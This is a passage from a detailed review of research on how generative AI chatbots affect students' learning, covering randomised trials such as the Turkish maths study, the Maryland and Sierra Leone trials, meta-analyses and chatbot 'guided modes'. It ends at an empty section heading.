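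Before the experiment, the researchers could not say which group would do better. Research on self-regulated learning (how people manage their own study) suggested that an easier search would improve students' understanding. Cognitive load theory suggested that students who made fewer connections themselves would remember less. The theory behind the optimistic account can therefore also predict harm, if the AI takes over germane load, the effort of making those connections, along with the other kinds of load.

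That seems to be roughly what happened. On a scale from 1 to 7, ChatGPT users reported less extraneous load than Google users (3.00 against 3.96) and less intrinsic load (3.16 against 4.43). The biggest difference was in germane load, the useful kind (3.14 against 4.79). Their advice then made an average of 1.20 relevant points, compared with 1.87 for the Google group. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the ChatGPT users' recommendations were no more alike than those of the Google users.

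A further analysis linked the weaker advice to the lower germane load. This link is less secure because the researchers randomly assigned the tool, not the amount of effort, and students' ratings of the three kinds of load overlapped a lot. The paper's sample question on germane load is about whether it was difficult to connect the content, which sounds more like a complaint than a sign of useful thinking. ChatGPT users also had to fill the whole 20 minutes, even if they finished early.

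Everyone in the experiment used a tool, so it shows only that people learned more with one kind of help than with another. Google users had to choose pages and put the facts together themselves. For Sam, that would be like getting several biology pages instead of a finished answer.

### What newer studies add

All three experiments involved university-age students using models from 2022 to 2024. Today's chatbots make fewer mistakes, which reduces one danger of copying but could also give pupils less reason to check answers or think for themselves.

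The seven experiments on AI summaries and web search are a much larger test of the question that Stadler and colleagues asked. Shiri Melumad, a co-author, describes the work in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025). The results supported the researchers' theory that people learn less deeply from a summary, even when the core facts are the same, because they do not find and combine the sources themselves. If the theory is right, more accurate chatbots will not fix the problem.

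*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports that novice programmers who used AI did better on the task but then remembered less and felt less ownership of their code. Kosmyna and colleagues found a similar pattern with essays.

Correlational studies provide weaker evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2025 study by Gerlich, in which people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. The link was strongest among the youngest participants, and offloading statistically accounted for at least part of it. But the link may exist because people who dislike hard thinking are more inclined to use AI.

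*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) comes closest to showing the process at work outside the laboratory. It uses millions of records of everyday maths practice on a commercial learning platform, from before ChatGPT's release to almost three years after it. The study compares problems that students could easily pass to AI with problems that they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students came to spend less time on the problems that AI could answer, and learned less from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and the records don't show which of them did. But most other changes in schools since 2022 would have affected both kinds of problem, so the pattern is hard to explain without AI.

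## What experiments have found when the AI is taken away

Records from a learning platform can show that something changed after ChatGPT arrived, but researchers have to decide who uses AI to find out whether it caused the change. They also have to take it away before the final test to find out whether anyone learned. In June, the EEF said there was an "urgent evidence gap" on how AI affects learning. By November, researchers had published more of these experiments than you would expect from that description, but very few with 13- to 15-year-olds in England.

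### The maths trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The students came from about fifty classes in the ninth to eleventh grades, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The youngest were about 14 or 15, the same age as some pupils in the EEF's trials.

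The students had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. The three groups differed only in what they could use while practising. One had its books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of the answer.

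During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. In the exam, GPT Base users scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot. GPT Tutor users did about as well as those students, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI had averaged 40 marks out of 100 both times (an invented figure), GPT Base users would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and GPT Tutor users 91 and about 40.

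Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting through the problems without learning to solve them. GPT Tutor was harder to use this way, which probably explains why it did so little harm. But GPT Tutor also used guidance that teachers had provided, as Walker, Fesler and colleagues point out in Stanford's November 2026 review. GPT Base relied on GPT-4 alone, which often made mistakes in maths in 2023. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers, which today's models give far less often.

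Students who used GPT Tutor also did no better in the exam than students who had only their books, although their practice grades had been more than twice as high. The EEF's tender mentions that students who used standard ChatGPT later did worse, but it leaves out the GPT Tutor result, which matters more for a fund that is about to test guided modes.

Turkish students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Hamsa Bastani's business school. This conflicts with the web-search experiments, in which people who had read AI summaries reported shallower knowledge. The Turkish students may have judged their learning by how well the practice went.

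The trial is strong evidence that pupils can do better work while learning less. It does not show how long the harm lasts, because each exam came at the end of the session.

### Better results with university students

Later experiments with ordinary chatbots have produced some gains, mostly among university students. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates at an American college to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision. Only some were allowed to use off-the-shelf AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher both times, but by less the second time.

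Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. The optimistic account of offloading predicts this kind of benefit, since handing over some of the writing left more time for the content. But the gain lasted only among students who used AI as a tutor, and faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of student who prefers explanations to finished paragraphs.

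In another experiment, 334 university students prepared for an exam with rewards for good scores (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*). Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook. This effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. An effect of 0.23 would move a student from the middle of the textbook group to above about 59% of it.

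Fischer and colleagues also made some students read alone before they could use the tutor, and these students did worse than those who had the tutor throughout. Making people wait for AI does not always help, though Kosmyna's suggestion that timing matters may still be right.

The largest favourable result came out in November 2026. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. Many instructors built tutors or coaches that questioned students, and most required an attempt before the AI would give an answer. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had both worked on the Turkish trial, were co-authors.

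Li and colleagues measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams and excluded classes whose exams allowed AI. They compared each class's results with those from earlier years, then checked whether scores had improved more in classes that already had the tools. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. The first estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.59, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large.

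Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare the instructors' designs with a standard chatbot and was too small to show which designs worked. The instructors also knew which classes had AI, and because they had volunteered to build the tools, they were probably keen for them to succeed and might have taught a little better that term.

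### The University of Maryland trial

A trial released a month earlier seemed to show the opposite. The University of Maryland had built an AI study assistant and wanted to test it before offering it to all 40,000 students. For the autumn term of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates.

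The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that professors had chosen. It gave direct answers by default, but professors could switch it to a tutoring mode. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, with weaker statistical evidence. The abstract on the working paper's official page, titled *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 figure.

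Students also used the course website less. In the same-course comparison, page views fell by 0.37 standard deviations, the number of active days by 0.51, and participation in online activities by 0.90. The estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, as for others.

Liu and colleagues think the assistant may have displaced other ways of learning. Some of this would be harmless, such as asking a chatbot for an essay deadline instead of looking it up. But the participation figure included quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, which are part of how students learn. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than their classmates to say they asked the professor fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback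 on the student's own work.

Hardly anyone used the assistant, which is a problem for this explanation. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access tried it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, adds that around 40% of these users had only one session and that just two professors had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term. He argues that a tool used so little should have had almost no effect.

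A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant affected only the 15% who used it, their grades would have to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the group's average by 0.37. A fall that large would move a typical student into the bottom 1% of the class, and asking a chatbot an occasional question is very unlikely to cause it.

If the fall in grades was real, something else about being in the assistant group must have caused most of it. Professors might have changed their teaching, or students might have taken the official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT more. The fall could also be due to chance. With only 15 professors in each group, a few strict markers or a few courses that make little use of the website could shift the average.

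The trial is also a poor test of learning without AI, because students in both groups could use other chatbots and course grades can include work done with them. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer that "we don't have clear findings from the study". The university has not yet made the assistant more widely available.

Liu's trial and Li's contradict each other less than their headline numbers suggest, because Li and colleagues tested tools that instructors had built into their courses, while most of the Maryland students in Liu's trial ignored the assistant. Li's measure of learning is also better, because nearly everyone took the exams under supervision.

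### Why the meta-analyses look favourable

The EEF's tender cites four meta-analyses, all with results that favour AI. Zhu and colleagues (2025) pooled 26 studies from primary school to university and found an overall benefit. Ma and Zhong found the same across 34 studies. Most of the 68 studies that Han and colleagues reviewed reported gains. Dong (2026) found that generative AI improved outcomes more than traditional approaches did, including in writing and higher-order thinking, although results differed between countries.

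Other researchers disagree about the size of the benefit. In a review of the evidence, Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, describes Zhu's average effect as small. It contrasts this with large effects in two other meta-analyses, of 69 and 51 experiments, and with work by Thoeni and Fryer that found no statistically meaningful impact.

A meta-analysis converts each study's result into an effect size and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. This reduces the role of chance, but it cannot correct a flaw that many of the studies share. For example, 80% of Han's studies were of university students, who have already shown that they can learn from books and lectures. They may get more from a chatbot than a 13-year-old who wants to finish a worksheet.

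Many of the studies were also short and tested students on work close to what they had just done with the AI, which can make a tool look more effective than it is. Han and colleagues noted that studies often lacked a strong design and rarely looked at long-term effects.

The most serious problem is that some researchers test students while the AI is still available, as Li and colleagues point out, so the scores measure performance with help. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base would look like a great success judged by practice grades but harmful judged by the exam. A meta-analysis that mixes the two kinds of score cannot show whether students learned.

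In Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis of 69 experiments, the measures of higher-order thinking were students' own reports rather than tests. Nearly a third of the experiments were about language learning, so the average may apply less well to maths or science.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that neither the length of the studies nor the type of test made a significant difference to the results, which is some evidence against either explanation. But if only a few studies were long, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of length. The type of test is also separate from whether students could use AI while taking it.

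The same meta-analysis found no significant difference between studies with ChatGPT-3.5 and those with ChatGPT-4. It suggests that classroom tasks rarely needed more than the older model could do. If so, results from 2023 may be less out of date than they look, at least where students used AI for explanations. Both models are far behind what pupils can use now.

### What Stanford's reviews found

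Reviews by Stanford's SCALE initiative kept only studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. Fesler and colleagues found 20 such studies in March 2026. For the update, published on 10 November, Walker and colleagues considered 868 new papers and kept 32. That brought the total to 52, of which 42 are about students' use of AI and 12 about educators' (two cover both).

"Strong" here refers more to a study's design than its size. The 52 papers include Kosmyna's essay experiment, despite its problems, and three programming experiments with between 20 and 24 students each. Some of the papers on students measured well-being or trust in AI rather than learning. The reviews also rely heavily on preprints. Researchers therefore know less about learning than the total suggests, although these papers are still a better guide than the hundreds that Stanford rejected.

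#### Producing work or supporting learning

Walker and colleagues distinguish between students who use AI to produce their work and those who use it to support their learning, for example through explanations or practice questions. Producing work with AI often led to worse results later. In a 2025 experiment by Barcaui, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with ChatGPT or with traditional resources. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, while the others spent 5.8, and did worse on a surprise test. They may have learned less only because they studied for less time. Teachers would still see this as a harm, since saving time is a large part of the chatbot's appeal.

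Gardella and colleagues paired 22 programmers at an American university with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, or another person. Copilot users did better during the task, but not when everyone repeated it alone. The maths-platform study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, suggests that something similar happens outside experiments. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer in supervised tests fell by about 25% on problems that students could easily give to AI, relative to other problems.

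Using AI for support had mixed results. Anand and Idan gave undergraduates, mostly engineers, three days to study topics in machine learning, and those with ChatGPT knew more at the end. Heldreth and colleagues tested an AI platform with 58 American high school students. The platform adapted a textbook and added quizzes. Students who used it remembered more than students with an ordinary digital textbook, but the quizzes might have helped without any AI.

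Among the papers added in November, the two largest experiments were less encouraging. Ozturk and colleagues tested personalised study messages written by GPT-4o in a trial of 28,833 students on an online economics course in Turkey. The messages raised midterm scores modestly but had no significant effect on the final exam. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths platform for 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14). The pupils answered fewer questions, because using the tutor took time, and did no better overall on a later test.

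How students use AI seems to matter, but no type of use guarantees a good or bad result. Students also tend to enjoy working with AI whether or not it helps them learn, so a school that judged a chatbot by a pupil survey could easily choose one that doesn't improve learning.

#### How long the effects last

Most of the experiments tested students immediately. The table shows five that illustrate the range of follow-up.

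| Test without AI | Study | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the session | Bastani and colleagues | GPT Base for maths practice | 17% lower than without AI |
| Straight away and a week later | Contractor and Reyes | Chatbot for studying and writing | Higher both times, with a smaller gain after a week |
| Straight away and 3 to 7 days later | Heldreth and colleagues | AI-adapted textbook with quizzes | Higher both times than with an ordinary digital textbook |
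| About a week later | Gardella and colleagues | Copilot for programming | No better than after working with a person |
| 45 days later | Barcaui | ChatGPT for preparing a presentation | Lower than with traditional resources |

Barcaui's experiment had the longest gap before testing and a bad result, but this does not show that gains from AI turn into losses after a month. Its students used AI to produce work, and nobody retested the students in the two favourable experiments after 45 days. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains.

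A long trial can still have a short follow-up. In one experiment, 770 Taiwanese high school students used an AI tutor during a five-month Python course and then took a certification test without help. The test measured the effect of months of use, but not what students still knew months after stopping. A six-week trial with a test in the final lesson would have the same limitation.

#### Results by age

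By a count of the papers in Stanford's tables, 17 of the 42 student studies involved school pupils, including one that also covered university students. Several of the 17 tested specially designed tools or compared one kind of AI with another. A teacher deciding whether to allow ChatGPT would most want studies that compared an ordinary chatbot with no AI and then tested pupils without AI, but very few did this.

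In schools, the results for ordinary chatbots look worse than at university. The Turkish students who had used GPT Base did worse than those who had not. In an experiment in England, pupils who used only a chatbot learned less than those who took notes. University results range from clear gains in Contractor and Reyes to losses in Barcaui. Younger pupils may be more likely to ask for the answer, or less able to judge it. But the two school experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and two experiments are too few to show that age caused the difference.

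### How large the gap is now

In June, Becky Francis said that the collection of robust evidence on learning had "barely begun", especially for under-16s. That was nearly right for the pupils the EEF wants to study, but already too strong for research on AI and learning in general. All 52 papers in Stanford's count were out by the end of that month, although the count did not appear until November.

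In the EEF's November announcement, she was more cautious in one respect, citing "significant gaps" in understanding AI's impact on learning, which fits the evidence well. But she also said that most research had focused on how AI can support teachers. That is true of the EEF's own earlier AI trials, whereas Stanford found more than three times as many strong papers on students as on educators.

The closest precedent for the EEF's programme is an experiment in England in which Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 Year 10 pupils study two passages by using a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, taking notes, or doing both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

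This is useful evidence that pupils are poor judges of what helps them learn. It does not show that the chatbot did harm, because no group simply read the passages, and note-taking may just be a very good way to study. The experiment also did not cover homework or revision, where pupils have more reason to want the answer quickly.

Stanford's reviews include one other experiment with pupils of this age in the UK. It compared human tutors with an AI tutor whose messages a person checked before they were sent, and involved 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10 at five schools. Its findings may not apply to ordinary use of ChatGPT, because few pupils have an adult approving every reply.

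Larger studies of under-16s exist elsewhere, but a large sample does not make up for a weak comparison. Barshay describes another project by Liu, in which 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona could use an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The higher scorers may have been keener on maths already, and the organisation that commissioned the study hopes to pay for a randomised trial to find out whether that explains the difference.

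The EEF's plans would extend the evidence on retention only a little. The University of Leeds team would test pupils after about three weeks, which is later than the one-week tests in the American experiments but sooner than Barcaui's test. The plans would add a delayed test of younger pupils in ordinary schools.

There is even less evidence on poorer pupils. Walker and colleagues say the new papers add little on whether AI narrows or widens educational inequalities. The existing signs are mostly worrying. According to Microsoft's review, the weakest students lost most from GPT Base in Turkey, and pupils from poorer households gained least from a six-week AI programme in Nigeria. First-generation students in Maryland also had larger losses, if that trial's results are real.

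None of this shows what would happen to disadvantaged pupils in England. Low marks, a poor household in Nigeria and parents without degrees are different from eligibility for free school meals, even if they often go together. Better-off pupils may gain more because they have help at home, or lose more because they use a paid subscription to do more of their homework. A trial can distinguish these possibilities only if it recruits enough disadvantaged pupils and records how they and their classmates use the AI.

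## Chatbots that guide instead of answering

The chatbot that gave hints in the Turkish maths trial did little harm to learning, but the researchers had to build it themselves in 2023. Several ordinary chatbots now offer pupils a similar setting. Google launched its version, Guided Learning, in Gemini in August 2025, and in November 2026 it announced plans to make this the default in its classroom software.

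### How a guided mode works

A chatbot's guided mode can run on the same AI model as its standard mode. In *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026), Kevin McKee of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, says companies normally train their models to be “helpful assistants that can do the work for the user”. A chatbot acting as a tutor has to hold back some of that help.

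Developers have two ways to make a model guide pupils instead of giving them answers. They can put hidden instructions before every conversation, or train the model further so that it tends to teach even when its instructions are short. Google and Eedi, a British maths platform, did both for a trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025). They used LearnLM, a version of Gemini with extra training in teaching. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models.

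The published instructions for that trial told LearnLM to keep its messages short, ask one question at a time, address the pupil's misconception and never give the answer. If the pupil answered correctly, LearnLM could send them back to the lesson or ask another question in case they had guessed. It was to use simpler language with pupils whom the software predicted would score below 50%. For each conversation, LearnLM also received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely mistake.

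Suppose Sam, the Year 9 pupil with the biology homework, now has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. He multiplies out the bracket as 3x − 4 = 18, forgetting to multiply the 4, and gets x = 7⅓. The answer looks odd to him, so he opens a chatbot.

In standard mode, Sam types in the equation and the chatbot replies that 3x − 12 = 18, so 3x = 30 and x = 10. He copies this down. The exchange takes a few seconds, and his mistake with the bracket never comes up.

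In guided mode, the chatbot asks what he has tried, and Sam types his first line. It suggests testing that line with x = 5 by working out 3(5 − 4) and then 3 × 5 − 4. He gets 3 and 11. The two should match, so he looks again and realises that the 3 has to multiply the 4 as well. After he finds x = 10, the chatbot gives him 2(x − 5) = 6 to see whether he can do it again.

### When a pupil just wants the answer

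The second exchange works only if Sam cooperates. If he types "just tell me", a guided chatbot might offer a smaller hint, solve a similar equation with different numbers, or give him the answer. Hidden instructions make a full answer less likely but cannot rule it out.

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports the best figures on this, from a trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted a solution accounted for 25% of all messages in the first week and 1% by the last week of November, although the figure rose to 6% in the final week. Gemini gave a direct solution in 7% of its messages at first and in 2% over the whole trial. Another Gemini model did the classifying, so these figures are approximate. The pupils were also working in pairs in a maths lesson with a teacher present, and a pupil at home in the evening may be more persistent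 in asking for answers.

Pupils might stop using a chatbot that guides them instead of answering. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used Khan Academy, an online practice platform whose AI tutor, Khanmigo, was set to coach them without giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year than those of the comparison group, who used other maths software and had small-group teaching. But most pupils hardly engaged with Khanmigo, and the researchers did not think the gains came from the AI, according to Chalkbeat, an American education news site.

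Switching to standard mode is even easier. Google's *AI and learning* describes Guided Learning as a path that people “can choose”, so they can also leave it. The researchers in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by locking every pupil's account to Guided Learning. A school can do something similar on its own accounts, but it can't control pupils' phones, where they can easily open ChatGPT or another chatbot.

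### Copilot, and Google's changes for schools

Microsoft announced two features of this kind for Copilot in October 2025. Learn Live, in the consumer version, is a voice tutor that teaches through questions and a shared whiteboard. The Study and Learn agent, in the version for schools and universities, helps students aged 13 and over study with activities such as flashcards and quizzes. None of the trials described here tested either feature. Microsoft and OpenAI design their education products more for teachers and limit pupils' use, according to Meltzer, whereas Google has offered Gemini directly to pupils.

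Earlier in 2026, Google turned Gemini on by default for all pupils, which surprised many American school districts. On 3 November, Chris Phillips, who runs the company's education business, announced a change of approach in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). Google began rolling out Guided Learning worldwide in Google Classroom, the software teachers use to set and collect work, starting with schools that already allowed Gemini. Gemini will run in guided mode when a school turns it on in Classroom.

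Guided Learning will also replace the AI summaries that pupils see in Google Search on school accounts, starting with a pilot in selected American schools. Google expects that, starting in early 2027, Gemini and its related AI tools will be off for school pupils until an administrator turns them on, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*.

Schools that want no AI at all will also lose Google Search. Phillips said that AI is too deeply integrated into Search for Google to simply turn it off. Lila Byock, who founded the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens, called this “bullying”. Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for children, said that Google could let schools turn off the AI summaries and keep the search engine. She called the offer a “choice that isn't really a choice”.

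Common Sense Media also rates the school version of Gemini as “high risk”, partly because its reviewers could easily get it to complete assignments. That rating covers Gemini as a whole. The group has not published a separate review of Guided Learning, but its reviewers thought the original version showed promise.

Making guided mode the default probably matters more than merely offering it, since a pupil in a hurry is unlikely to choose the slower option. The timing could be awkward for the EEF's trials, which start in spring 2027, because a team that wants some pupils to use Gemini in standard mode may have to check that their school accounts still allow it.

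### The trial in Sierra Leone

Google DeepMind announced its main evidence for Guided Learning on 9 June 2026, the day after the EEF opened its fund, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). The evidence comes from a trial that Google DeepMind ran with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for children who are learning least. The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to Guided Learning.

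For eight weeks, those classes were to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with it in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The comparison classes had their usual lessons. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the maths tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

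Pupils in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large. The estimate adjusts for pupils' earlier scores, which is reasonable because the Guided Learning classes started slightly behind. The result is statistically significant only with this adjustment; without it, the effect is 0.216.

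Stronger pupils gained the most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's earlier maths score. This implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above the average and 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below it. The researchers suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker pupils back. However, pupils' reading scores at the start of the trial made no clear difference to their gains.

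A more surprising result appears only in the appendix. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse than their comparison group, by 0.08. The grade 7 result may be due to chance, since there were only 16 classes, but the gap between the year groups is large. It would be useful to know whether the younger pupils found Gemini's questions too hard.

The trial is good evidence that lessons built around Guided Learning can work better than ordinary lessons in these schools. It cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the rest of the package, which included tablets or computers, pair work and lessons that teachers had planned in a new way. The researchers call the teachers' contribution essential. In an English school with plenty of computers and qualified maths teachers, the same chatbot might add less.

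Google has also released early results, reported by Rojas, from a half-day trial with more than 300 students at the University of Tokyo. Students who studied statistics with standard online resources improved their test scores by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1 points. The difference of 2.8 points is modest, and Google had not published the full report when it released the figures.

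### Eedi's tutor for one mistake at a time

The first Eedi trial is the UK experiment with supervised AI tutoring in Stanford's reviews. Its pupils' ages make it closer to the EEF's plans. Eedi sets multiple-choice maths questions in which each wrong option matches a particular misconception, so the software can identify the likely misconception from a pupil's wrong answer.

Over seven weeks in May and June 2025, the trial compared ways of responding to a pupil's first wrong answer. Of the 165 pupils, 91 got a pre-written hint. The other 74 got an online chat with a tutor, and the software randomly assigned each chat to either a human working alone or LearnLM with a human checking every message. Both kinds of chat looked the same on screen, so pupils' opinions of AI are unlikely to have affected the comparison.

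Almost all the tutored pupils got the question right on their second attempt (93.0% with LearnLM and 91.2% with a human, against 65.4% with a hint). This is weak evidence of learning, because they had just discussed that question. The first question on the next topic was a better test. Pupils got it right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's lead over hints is fairly certain. Its lead over human tutors could be between −1.4 and +12.4 percentage points, so it may have been no better.

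LearnLM also had help from supervising tutors, who sent about three-quarters of its messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in because it kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor imagined a typical pupil's response as “I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?” Without an adult to cut the questions short, more pupils might have given up.

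A second trial began in spring 2026. In Eedi's *Launched*, the company describes a 12-week study of 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools. This time each pupil stays in one of four groups throughout:

- practice questions and pre-recorded videos;
- an AI tutor that receives the question and the likely misconception;
- the same AI tutor with added information about the pupil, such as past mistakes;
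- a human tutor without AI.

Human tutors still check every AI message. The main outcome is a standardised maths test, a stricter measure than the next question on the platform. According to the trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the researchers chose the group sizes mainly to compare the two AI tutors. With the 1,200 pupils originally planned, they would have had about a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two tutors. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none appear to be public yet.

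Both trials test a much narrower use of AI than a pupil opening Gemini to ask for help with algebra. In Sam's case, LearnLM would have started with his answer of 7⅓ and a note that he had probably not multiplied the second term. An open chatbot would have to find that out from Sam, who may not know what he did wrong. Eedi's tutor also appears whenever a pupil gets a question wrong, so pupils don't have to ask for it. Good results would therefore be more relevant to purpose-built tutors, such as those the government wants for schools, than to a guided mode that pupils choose to use.

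*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, offers some support for this kind of structure. Their AI tutor had no overall benefit. Results were most encouraging when it was part of a system that made pupils master each step before moving on, but these gains were only marginally significant.

The next study of Eedi should be much larger. *Bridging the Gap* describes a plan to randomly assign about 236 classes, with around 5,900 pupils, in UK state secondary schools during 2026–27. The study will look particularly at whether pupils from low-income families benefit differently.

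### What the Goblins study can and can't show

Goblins, the AI maths tutor in Liu's Arizona study, guides pupils step by step. Pupils can type, talk or draw on a virtual whiteboard. Teachers chose which problems to set and for whom. The study linked solving at least two problems a week to test scores 0.11 standard deviations higher.

On its website, Goblins presents this link as an effect of its product and compares it to a difference in the quality of teaching. But the researchers compared users with similar classmates who had the same teachers, instead of deciding at random who would use Goblins. Their method removes some differences between the groups, but not all. For example, if two classmates start the year with the same maths score and one then misses a day of school most weeks, she will solve fewer problems on Goblins and also miss lessons, so she will probably do worse in the test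 even if Goblins has no effect.

The bias could also go the other way. Some teachers may have set more problems for pupils who were falling behind, which would make Goblins look less useful than it is.

The small amount of practice is another reason for doubt. The company estimates that two problems take about five minutes, or roughly three hours over a school year. Barshay reports that Accelerate, which commissioned the study, equated the higher scores with about three extra months of learning. That would be a very large gain from three hours' work, and it seems more likely that keener pupils account for part of the difference.

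Effect sizes converted into months or years of progress are hard to compare. The Sierra Leone report converts an effect a little over twice as large into 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress, about five to seven times as long. The two calculations use different benchmarks, and pupils in poorer countries typically make less progress in a year.

The study is more useful as evidence on how much pupils use a tutor. Half of them reached two problems a week, which is good for educational software. But only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. Barshay notes that this fits the “five-percent problem”, a rule of thumb that only about 5% of pupils use a learning program as much as its makers recommend. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Guided Learning classes completed the 12 hours the researchers asked for. Unlike with homework, teachers there scheduled the sessions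 in lesson time and a monitor at each school kept the devices working.

### Guided mode against standard mode

The companies that make these tools helped to run or pay for several of the trials.

| Study | Comparison | Funding or support | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Learning in Sierra Leone | Usual maths lessons | Gates Foundation and Google.org | Google DeepMind led the research, Fab AI the evaluation |
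| First Eedi trial | Pre-written hints and human tutors | Google, and foundations that support Eedi's research | Google and Eedi |
| Second Eedi trial | Practice with videos, and human tutors | No outside funder named in Eedi's announcement | Eedi, with Google DeepMind |
| Goblins in Arizona | Similar pupils who used it less or not at all | Accelerate | University of Maryland |

The results are still worth taking seriously, because the Sierra Leone researchers registered their plan in advance, used an outside company for the tests and published the unflattering grade 7 figures. But Google also decides which of its products to test and where. A trial by a funder with nothing to sell, such as the EEF, would be a valuable check.

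The comparison groups are a bigger limitation for a teacher choosing a chatbot setting, because none of these four studies compared a guided chatbot with the same chatbot in standard mode. The Turkish trial made that comparison, and the EEF now plans to do so.

Contractor and Reyes describe two other experiments that come close, with conflicting results. In one, guided use of AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use made almost no difference. In the other, 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto and then practised for about 20 minutes. Some could only browse the web, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. In an exam without AI, neither ChatGPT group scored significantly higher or lower than the web-only group. Both ChatGPT groups attempted fewer practice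 questions. The advice did not stop ChatGPT from giving students answers, so a setting that withholds them might have worked differently.

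## The three trials, design by design

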